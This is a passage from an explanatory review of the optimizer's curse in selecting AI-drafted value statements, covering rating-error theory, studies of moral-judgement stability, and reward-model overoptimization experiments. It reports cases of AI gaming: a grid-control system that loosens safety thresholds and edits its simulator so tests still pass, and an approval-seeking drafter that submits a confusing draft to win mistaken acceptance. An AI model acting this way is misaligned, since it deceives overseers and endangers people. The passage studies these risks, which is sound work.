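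To investigate which kind of error ratings have, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are models trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were also roughly normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also searched for strings with very high scores, but the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average.

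This is fairly good evidence that these two models' scores don't have heavy tails in the range that matters for a few thousand candidates. It is weaker evidence about errors, since the researchers measured scores and had no true values to compare them with. A sample of 30,000 also can't rule out enormous scores that occur once in a million. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for human panels.

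### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails are not enough if a draft's error depends on how good the draft is. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, target values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Drafts within one standard deviation of the average get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other drafts are rated at exactly their target value. The ratings are unbiased for every draft, and none of the distributions has a heavy tail.

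About 3 drafts in 100,000 deserve a rating of 4 or more, but about 1.8 percent of all drafts are middling ones that get such a rating by luck, more than 500 for every excellent one. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected value of the selected draft approaches the average, 0, in the limit. That seems to be a slip, because the better middling drafts are still more likely to get a high rating, which makes the limit 1. Either way, the search eventually stops finding better drafts, whereas it would keep finding them if the errors were independent and light-tailed.

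El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which stricter selection drives the expected true score towards minus infinity. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their distribution has a heavier tail for worse proposals. Organisers could therefore check that their ratings are unbiased and equally variable for good and bad drafts, and still miss the problem.

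Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked at dependence more generally. If value and error are both normal and correlated with each other, and value varies more than error, they found that selecting for high ratings still selects for high value. In the notation of the normal model, with $c$ for the covariance between value and error, a rating far above average corresponds to a target value above average by a fraction

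$$\frac{t^2+c}{t^2+s^2+2c}$$

of that distance. If error varies more than value, though, the fraction can be negative. Suppose target values have a standard deviation of 0.5, errors have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is -0.6, so that the panel tends to overrate bad drafts and underrate good ones. The fraction is then about -0.08, and the panel would do better to adopt the draft with the lowest rating. This might happen if, say, the worst drafts promised everything and the best ones were honest about trade-offs, although a correlation that strong seems unlikely.

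In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the errors have a power-law tail and the largest errors go to the proposals with the lowest true scores. Selection then drives the chosen proposal's true score to its minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter, because in their construction a lighter tail means a proposal must be worse to get an error of a given large size. These constructed examples show what is possible but don't estimate how often ratings behave this way.

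### What a seven-point scale changes

A rating on a scale from 1 to 7 can be wrong by at most 6 points, so the theorems about unbounded errors don't strictly apply. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their reward models and add that a bounded score can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

A bounded scale also creates ties at the top. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is excellent, and each of nine raters gives an excellent draft a 7 with probability 0.9. The other drafts are decent and get a 7 from each rater with probability 0.4. Among 100,000 drafts, about 39 excellent ones and about 26 decent ones will get a perfect 7.0. If the organisers choose among these at random, they adopt an excellent draft about 60 percent of the time. Rating a million drafts would produce ten times as many ties in the same proportions, so it would not improve those odds. With 18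 raters, nearly all the perfect scores would go to excellent drafts.

The rating scale also limits how much one person's objection can count. Suppose eight people give a draft a 7, and the ninth gives it a 1 because she has noticed a loophole that could lead to disaster. The average is 6.33, which still beats a draft that all nine people gave a 6. Her objection can lower the average by at most two thirds of a point, whether the loophole would cause a minor annoyance or a catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar problem with a stock-trading system. If its designers squeeze profits into a fixed range, the system has no incentive to avoid losses beyond the end of that range.

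Even if the true values are bounded as well, selection can pick the worst option. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) measure both human value and its proxy on a scale from 0 to 1. In their example, a system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth at 0 because it makes two trains collide. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the collision a 1 is correct for 75 percent of the settings, yet a system that maximises it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no option as perfect, a single error is always enough to make the worst option score highest, however many options there are. They also prove that in a continuous world, a proxy can be as accurate as anyone likes across nearly all situations and still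 peak at the worst possible one.

But Cross and colleagues show only that such proxies exist, and they expect the most natural proxies to be much better. In their proofs, the error falls on the worst option. If a panel made one large error on a random draft out of 1,000, the chance that it fell on the worst draft would be 1 in 1,000.

### A machine that chooses what to submit

An AI drafter may also decide which of its drafts people get to see. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) compare three strategies for a machine that puts one proposal to a person, who can accept it or keep what she has. She judges both options with random errors of the same typical size.

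- The "natural" strategy maximises the expected value of the better of the two options, as if she would always recognise it.
- The "corporate" strategy maximises the chance that she accepts.
- The "collaborative" strategy maximises the expected value of whatever she ends up with, given that she may choose wrongly.

Suppose first that the machine knows exactly what she values. If she makes no errors, the natural and collaborative strategies propose the best option, but the corporate one may propose anything better than what she has, since she is certain to accept it. If she makes errors, all three propose the best option, because it is also the one she is most likely to accept. Benavoli and colleagues call the natural and corporate strategies "ideally the best ones", which is hard to reconcile with these results, since only the corporate strategy can miss the best option.

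The strategies also lead to different choices when the machine is unsure what she values, as any real drafter would be. Suppose it estimates that draft A is 0.3 points better than the current text, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that draft B is 0.5 points better, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Her errors in judging each text have a standard deviation of 0.3. On Benavoli and colleagues' formulas, she would accept A 74 percent of the time and B 71 percent of the time, so the machine submits A under the corporate strategy. But her expected gain is 0.25 points with A and 0.60 with B, because B might be far better than the current text and she would usually reject it if it were worse. Under the other two strategies, the machine submits B.

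In this example, a drafter that seeks approval is merely too cautious. It becomes dangerous if people's errors are larger for some drafts than for others, a possibility the model excludes. Suppose both drafts are half a point worse than the current text, but one is clear and the other is confusing, so her error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the clear draft and 1 for the confusing one. She would wrongly accept the clear draft 12 percent of the time and the confusing one 32 percent of the time. A drafter that maximised acceptance would submit the confusing one, even though its only aim was approval.

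In this model, Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if the machine is certain of her values and she makes errors, it always does better for her by acting without asking. It therefore has a reason to seek her ratification only if it is uncertain about her values.

### Searching for outcomes after ratification

Once people adopt a statement, an AI system has to act on it. A capable system may search a vast number of possible outcomes for those that best satisfy the statement. This search is a second round of selection on any errors in the statement, with far more candidates than any panel could read.

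*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this kind of search. A designer has true preferences over outcomes and gives the system an imperfect version of them. In one example, a system runs software for an energy grid and tries to minimise outages while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that cause them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A system acting at random could hardly do such damage, because getting any change into the software takes skill.

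Their main theorem is about how much information an objective must contain to be safe:

$$I \ge \frac{d}{p}$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits the objective carries about the designer's true preferences, and $d$ measures how far the required performance exceeds what a system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. The term $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. Dividing by $p$ matters because an outcome is no use if the system can't reach it. If each outcome is possible in only one situation in a million, the objective has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes for one to be reliably within the system's reach.

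Suppose the required performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.01. Then $d$ is about 2.3 bits, and if $p$ is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A ten-page value statement stored as plain text takes up about 240,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because singling out one safe outcome in a complex environment could take terabytes.

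This may not rule out short value statements, for two reasons. First, a language model has already learned a great deal about human preferences from its training data, which counts towards the total along with the text. Second, the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other, but real principles, such as a rule against deceiving people, cover countless outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement would stay just as large. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group usually contained at least one attainable outcome, the requirement would be much smaller.

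They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a penalty for moving away from a simple default behaviour makes the system search less hard for high-scoring outcomes. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can provide, some objective and search strength will do better than the default. The designer would still have to find that strength without being able to observe the true preferences.

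## How unstable human moral ratings are, and what counts as error

The calculations so far assume that the error in one person's rating of a draft has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI-drafted value statements. But when researchers have asked people the same moral questions more than once, people have changed their answers fairly often.

### Asking the same moral question again

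In the largest recent study of this kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The researchers invited everyone to five sessions of 60 pairs, up to three days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished the study judged each of them ten times. The order of the features and the position of the patients changed at random, which made the repeats hard to recognise.

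On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

These percentages are easy to misread as the chance that two answers differ, which is higher. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The measure also can't get near 100 percent. A participant who tossed a coin for all ten answers would depart from his most common answer only about 38 percent of the time, so 20 percent is more than halfway to pure chance.

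Of the 1,410 people who began the study, 1,227 passed the attention checks and only 132 completed all five sessions. The researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. People who stay in a repetitive survey are probably more careful than those who leave, so the general public may be less consistent than the group analysed.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already run two smaller studies with ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other. They report instability of about 10 to 18 percent for controversial pairs of patients in their abstract, but 10 to 14 percent in their detailed results for the four pairs that really divided the participants. When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people repeated their answer about 99 percent of the time.

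Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. In the larger of these two studies, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair). They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as nearly tied.

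Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their choices more often on harder pairs. They conclude that instability is not just random noise, but random noise would produce the same pattern. If a person's view of each patient varies by the same amount from day to day, that variation will reverse close choices more often than easy ones. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person may simply be indifferent between two patients, and so can switch between them without changing her mind.

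Both teams also looked for changes in how people decide. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (-0.12). Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session's answers usually made more errors the later the researchers tested it.

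Two models of the same person disagree partly because each is fitted to only a few dozen answers. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who each followed a fixed rule. Models of a simulated person's different sessions agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, compared with about 80 percent for a real person's. So people seem to change how they decide, but by much less than the 20 percent disagreement suggests.

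Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 percent of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. The real gap between people's agreement with themselves and with strangers is probably wider, because the researchers fitted each model in the same-person comparison to one session, but used all of each person's sessions to compare different people. Models fitted to fewer answers are noisier, which lowers their agreement.

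The participants in both studies were laypeople who answered questions about hypothetical patients, and neither study lasted more than about two weeks. Doctors might answer more consistently, and people might change their views more over several years.

### From changed choices to rating errors

We can't convert these percentages into points on a seven-point scale, because a choice between two options shows only which one a person prefers, not by how much. Suppose the difference she sees between two drafts varies from day to day, following a normal distribution. She will reverse her usual choice 10 percent of the time if the average difference is 1.28 times the standard deviation. This would happen if the difference averaged half a point with a standard deviation of 0.39, or two points with a standard deviation of 1.56, but her ratings would be four times as noisy in the second case.

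Choices also don't reveal changes in judgment that leave the options in the same order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used a seven-point scale instead. They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, then repeated the questions six to eight days later. People changed 49 percent of their ratings, by an average of 1.9 points, but only 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or back.

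The two kinds of measure can rank questions differently by how stable the answers are. Fewer people crossed the midpoint in a dilemma about a transplant (8 percent) than in one about a baby (12 percent), so the transplant judgements look more stable. But the correlation between people's first and second ratings was also lower for the transplant (0.61 compared with 0.74). A correlation depends on how much people differ from one another. If most people give nearly the same rating, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation, and the people who crossed the midpoint on the transplant moved by 4.6 points on average.

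The sizes of the changes allow a rough estimate of the error. The average squared change across the six dilemmas was about 2.6. Each change combines the variation in two ratings, so a single rating has a variance of about 1.3, or a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. This estimate covers only error that changes from week to week.

### Moods, tastes and shared reactions

Suppose a rater gives draft 11 a 7, while the population's average would be 5.4. She may have been in a generous mood, in which case she might give it a 6 next week. She may have a lasting preference for the draft's approach that most people don't share. Or nearly everyone, including her, may react well at first to a reassuring phrase in the draft and less well after some thought.

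Adding raters reduces the effect of both moods and personal tastes, while asking the same raters again reduces only the effect of moods. Neither method removes the effect of a reaction that everyone shares.

Researchers usually separate such effects with a statistical model. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), a study of ratings of conversations with AI systems, the rating of item $i$ by person $j$ is

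$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ reflects how good the item is and $v_j$ reflects how generous the person is in general. Everything else goes into $\varepsilon_{ij}$. If each person rates each item only once, this last term mixes passing moods with lasting tastes for particular items, and only repeated ratings can separate them. A reaction that everyone shares is harder still to find, because it becomes part of $u_i$ and looks like quality.

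No published study seems to estimate all these effects for ratings of values or AI behaviour, but several measure one or two of them. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the average correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, so about two thirds of the variance among people rating the same dilemma came from lasting differences between them, and about one third from variation between occasions.

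Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also list earlier results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements, a task closer to rating a value statement. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. Each score combined several statements, so ratings of a single statement would probably be less stable.

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used AI outputs. Ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of 29 when their first preference was slight. The other 32 percent matches what one would expect from people who depart from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, the top of the range for kidney choices. (Some of them may only have moved to "about the same", which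 the survey allowed.)

Lasting differences can be large even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27 percent of the variance in their ratings came from differences between the responses. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. The experts held different views on what an AI should do for users asking about mental health, so their disagreement probably didn't come only from carelessness or mood.

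Personal differences also show up in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of how people judge emotional situations, raters' departures from the consensus on half of the situations correlated at 0.66 with their departures on the other half. Some of these differences may reflect general habits, such as preferring the top of the scale, whose effects would cancel out if the same people rated every draft.

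*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both individual and shared error in the harm ratings. The paper compared people's ratings of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. But the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so these differences almost entirely cancelled out.

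Averaging did not remove the gap between two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which had mean ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. That gap equals about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and a larger panel of similar people would not remove it. One of the requests mentions "ignoring alarms", so some raters may have thought it was more dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute which requests are equivalent.

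They also found that people with more consistent ratings tended to rate requests as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise around a common average. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the 13-point difference.

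These results help us judge whether the running example is realistic. Suppose nine people rate 16 drafts whose target values vary as much as before. If their ratings were as reliable as the mental-health experts', they would overrate the winner by about 0.23 points. If they disagreed as much as people did about the sacrificial dilemmas, they would overrate it by about 0.9 points, or less if some of the disagreement came from some raters being more generous to every draft, which cancels out when the drafts are compared. The example's 0.62 is between the two, but neither task is much like judging a value statement.

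Suppose the example's error divides as it did in the dilemmas, with two thirds coming from lasting taste and one third from mood. If the same nine people rated every draft twice, the overrating would fall from 0.62 to 0.54. If 18 people each rated every draft once, which takes the same number of ratings, it would fall to 0.36.

### What the rating should measure

A taste or a shared reaction counts as an error only if it moves the rating away from the target value, so organisers have to decide what the target is. Bell and colleagues asked people separately whether they agreed with a principle and whether it would be appropriate for governing AI behaviour. The answers could easily differ, since someone may believe strongly in keeping the Sabbath without wanting an AI to enforce it on everyone.

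The choice of target doesn't affect the ratings themselves. In the running example, the winner of 16 drafts is rated about 1.25 points above the average draft, whatever the organisers are trying to measure. The target determines how much of that lead is error:

$$\text{overrating} = 1.25 \times \text{share of the variance in ratings that counts as error}$$

The table applies this formula to four targets. It divides the panel's error into two thirds taste and one third mood, as before. It also assumes that one fifth of the variance in the population's average scores comes from first reactions that would disappear after reflection, though that figure is invented.

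| Target value | What counts as error | Overrating |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average score after reflection | Raters' moods, the panel's own tastes and hasty reactions that everyone shares | 0.75 |
| The population's average score now | Raters' moods and the panel's own tastes | 0.62 |
| These nine people's average score over many occasions | Raters' moods | 0.21 |
| These nine people's average score on this occasion | Nothing | 0 |

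A council with its own authority might reasonably use its settled opinion as the target, in which case its tastes are part of the target value.

High stability doesn't show that ratings measure considered opinion, so hasty agreement can be hard to detect. A draft rule that an assistant should always respect a person's wishes may sound right to everyone until they think about someone in a suicidal crisis. If nobody thinks of that case, the ratings could be unanimous and stay the same each time the survey is repeated.

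Stable ratings can also hide differences in what people think they are rating. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both could give consistent ratings while rating different qualities.

Changes of mind are harder to classify. Suppose a rater gives a draft a 6, then thinks of a case it handles badly and gives it a 4 a week later. The 6 was probably too high if the ratings are meant to measure her considered opinion, but if they are meant to measure her opinion on the day, neither rating contains an error, because her opinion changed.

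Keswani and colleagues argue that when people change their minds, which opinion an AI should follow depends on why they changed. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a quicker way to finish. These explanations would call for opposite treatment, and we can't tell from a record of people's choices which one is right. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons.

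Some evidence suggests that reasons explain only a small share of short-term changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed 241 of their participants a third time, about a week after the second survey. Only 16 percent said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes in ratings. People who had changed a rating between the first two surveys were also more likely to change it again by the third. A change based on reasons should last, although someone still thinking a question through might change her answer twice. Most changes over a week or two therefore seem closer to noise than to moral progress.

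The curse can occur even when every change of opinion is sincere. Suppose public support for each draft really varies from month to month, and a panel measures it perfectly. The highest-rated draft will tend to be at a temporary peak, so support for it will tend to fall after it is adopted. If people have to live with the statement for years, the sensible target is their average support over those years. A temporary rise in support then counts as error, even though nobody was mistaken about their own opinion.

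### If endorsement makes a statement right

All of this assumes that a rating is an attempt to measure something. Constructivists in ethics might object. They hold that moral claims are true because of some procedure or point of view, not independently of what anyone thinks.

The version that best fits ratification comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Even a fair criminal trial can reach the wrong verdict, because there is a fact about whether the defendant committed the crime. But a series of fair bets has no independent standard for who should end up with the money, so any result is fair as long as the bets were. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. If ratification works the same way, people can't overrate the winning draft, because ratifying it makes it the right statement of their values.

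The survey evidence gives this view some support. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research suggesting that people often have no opinion until someone asks them, and then form one from whatever comes to mind. In one dataset, a person rated the same AI reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These ratings are hard to explain as mistaken estimates of a single correct rating.

But the objection works only if this panel's verdict on this occasion is itself the standard, and many constructivists would reject that. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Sharon Street argues that a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements. A quick rating may not withstand it, so by this standard a person can overrate a draft even though nothing outside her own point of view determines its value. A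 panel can also be wrong if the standard is what the whole public would endorse, or what the same nine people would endorse on most days. In each case the rating can differ from the standard, so the curse still applies.

The same is true when people form their preferences on the spot. If someone would choose A over B in 75 percent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a real but weak preference. Her average response across contexts can then serve as the target, and her answer on a particular day will differ from it partly by chance. (People with no opinion at all also have an average response, but there is little reason to want an AI to follow it.)

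Organisers can find out which standard they hold by imagining that nine new raters give draft 11 a 4.6 after the first panel gave it a 5.9. If this would lower their estimate of how much people support the draft, they were using the first rating as an estimate, and the optimizer's curse applies to it. They might instead consider the second panel irrelevant, just as election officials ignore a poll taken the week after the vote. That position is coherent and may justify treating draft 11 as validly adopted, but it would not justify telling anyone that the public rates the draft at 5.9.

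## Reward-model experiments with a known true score

Organisers can't look up a draft's true value, whichever target value they choose, so they can't measure how far the winning draft falls short of its rating. Machine-learning researchers avoid this problem by treating a model's scores as the true scores.

In these experiments, a large reward model, called the gold model, stands in for the human public, and its score for an answer is the gold score. A language model writes many answers to a set of prompts, and the gold model picks the better answer in each pair. A smaller reward model then learns to predict those choices, and its score for an answer is the proxy score. The language model next writes $n$ answers to a new prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score and look up its gold score. The proxy score corresponds to a panel's rating, and the gold score to the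 target value.

A gold model can easily score a million answers, so researchers can study selection from far more answers than any panel could rate. They also don't need a new batch of answers for each $n$, because they can use one pool of 8,192 answers to calculate the average result over every possible group of 16 or 1,000.

### How much selection a search applies

Researchers usually plot these scores against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much selection changes the mix of outputs. If $p(y)$ is the chance that the language model writes output $y$ in one attempt, and $q(y)$ is the chance that $y$ is the output they end up keeping, then

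$$\text{KL} = E_{y \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The ratio is an output's probability with selection divided by its probability without selection, and the average is over the outputs that selection keeps. Without selection, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero.

For best-of-$n$, the ratio depends only on how an output ranks. Let $u$ be the share of all possible outputs that score lower than $y$. Any of the $n$ attempts could produce $y$, and $y$ then wins if the other $n-1$ attempts all score lower, so the ratio is $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

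$$\ln n + (n-1)\,E[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$. For 16 drafts this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8.

| Drafts ($n$) | KL | $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ | $m(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 3.80 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 4.27 |

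The last column is the winner's lead in the normal model, in standard deviations of the ratings. In every row it is between 1.28 and 1.35 times $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, so in that model the winner's rating and its target value both rise almost linearly with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. A bend in the experimental results is a sign that the model has left something out.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when the language model is unlikely to write the same output twice. If the model could write only two texts, each half the time, the best of 16 would almost always be the better text, and the KL divergence would be 0.69 instead of the 1.8 the formula gives. Near-duplicate drafts have the same effect. In the earlier example of four distinct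 statements copied four times each, choosing among the 16 drafts applies only as much selection as choosing among four, a KL divergence of about 0.6.

### When the true score stops rising

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the gold-and-proxy method on models from the GPT-3 family, and later work still follows their design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random error. The proxies made errors only because they didn't fully learn the gold model's scoring.

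As the search grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Write $d$ for $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and measure scores from the average unselected answer. Gao and colleagues found that the winner's gold score closely follows

$$R(d) = \alpha d - \beta d^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement at the start and $\beta$ determines how quickly losses catch up. They chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, and its predictions were accurate.

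On this curve, searching somewhat too far lowers the gold score only slightly. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 100 answers, searching through 1,000 would lose about 8 percent of the gain, and searching through about five million would lose all of it.

Larger proxies had a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$, and both changed smoothly with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

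The gap between the winner's proxy and gold scores was almost the same whether a 1.2-billion-parameter or a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. The larger model produced better answers and gained less from selection. If this held for value statements, a more capable drafter would write better drafts, but the winner's rating would be no more trustworthy. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this result is weak evidence for a general rule.

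The proxy score also rises roughly in a straight line as $d$ grows, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that line's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. This fits the normal model, where the two slopes differ by a factor equal to the reliability. But the difference does not cleanly measure the optimizer's curse. The proxy line bends slightly, and Gao and colleagues had rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's judgements, which probably removed part of the inflation before they measured it. A panel's raw ratings are not rescaled in this way.

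Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the proxy on fresh judgements between rounds of reinforcement learning, which trains the writer itself to get high proxy scores. Under their simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy reduces the later losses but leaves the regressional part unchanged.

### Why normal noise can't explain the fall

In the normal model, a fixed share of every improvement in the winner's rating is real, however long the search goes on. This kind of noise can slow the gold score's rise but can't make the score fall.

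Gao and colleagues prove this for independent normal noise and, approximately, for noise confined to a very narrow range. They conclude that the fall they observed must have another source. Independent errors with heavy tails could produce a fall, as the earlier theorems show. But Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, and on this view $\beta$ mainly measures how poorly a proxy scores unusual answers. Suppose longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. This works for ordinary answers, but a long search finds extremely long ones, and the proxy still rewards extra length that no longer improves them.

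Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-$n$ as subject to the winner's curse. They also state a theorem that the true score changes direction at most once as the search grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", and a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeats the word. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because it allows the true score to rise throughout.

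Khalaf and colleagues also state the theorem too broadly, applying it to any true score that is bounded and never negative. Suppose drafts rated in the bottom half are worth 0, and those rated in the top half but below the top 1 percent are worth 1. Drafts in the top 1 percent are slick and worth 0, except for the top 0.01 percent, which are excellent and worth 1. The winner's expected value is 0.49 with one draft, 0.92 with 8, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if drafts' average true value changes direction at most once as their ratings rise, which may be common in practice. But organisers who have seen a longer search make things worse can't be sure that an even longer one would make them worse still.

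Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the peak if there is only one. It needs the true scores of a sample of outputs. A gold model can supply these scores, but a ratifying panel has no access to them.

### More drafts without more judgements

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Suppose that each possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The selector has seen the results of $M$ comparisons, and its search has a KL divergence of at most $K$. Then the expected gain in gold score over an unselected answer is at most

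$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum limits what a given amount of selection can achieve. Excellent answers are rare, so a selector can return them regularly only by making them much more likely, which requires a large KL divergence. For the best of 16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and a selector with perfect ratings would gain 1.77.

The second term comes from counting the judged answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. In this model the comparisons give no information about unjudged answers, so picking one of those has an expected gain of zero. The selector therefore can't do better than the best of the relevant judged answers, and the expected gain from that answer grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of such answers.

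Suppose people make 100 comparisons between drafts of a value statement, all drafts are relevant, and target values have a standard deviation of half a point. The expected gain is then at most 1.63 points, whether the AI wrote 200 drafts or a million. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit would be 2.23 points.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in step with $\ln(pM)$, because selecting less wastes information and selecting more risks favouring the proxy's errors. Since the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is close to $\ln n - 1$ for large $n$, their advice amounts to increasing the number of drafts in proportion to the number of comparisons, so an organiser who wants to search twice as many drafts should collect twice as many comparisons. The earlier example with a fixed budget of 144 ratings is consistent with this advice.

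They also show that a selector can get within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when both $K$ and the number of comparisons are large. The selector compares every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, then picks the best relevant one, or the best of a random few if $K$ is small. The proxy in this part of the proof is the expected gold score given all the comparisons, so on average the winner is not overrated. The theorem therefore shows that having few judgements limits the true gain even for a selector that has fully corrected for the curse.

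#### The test of the formula

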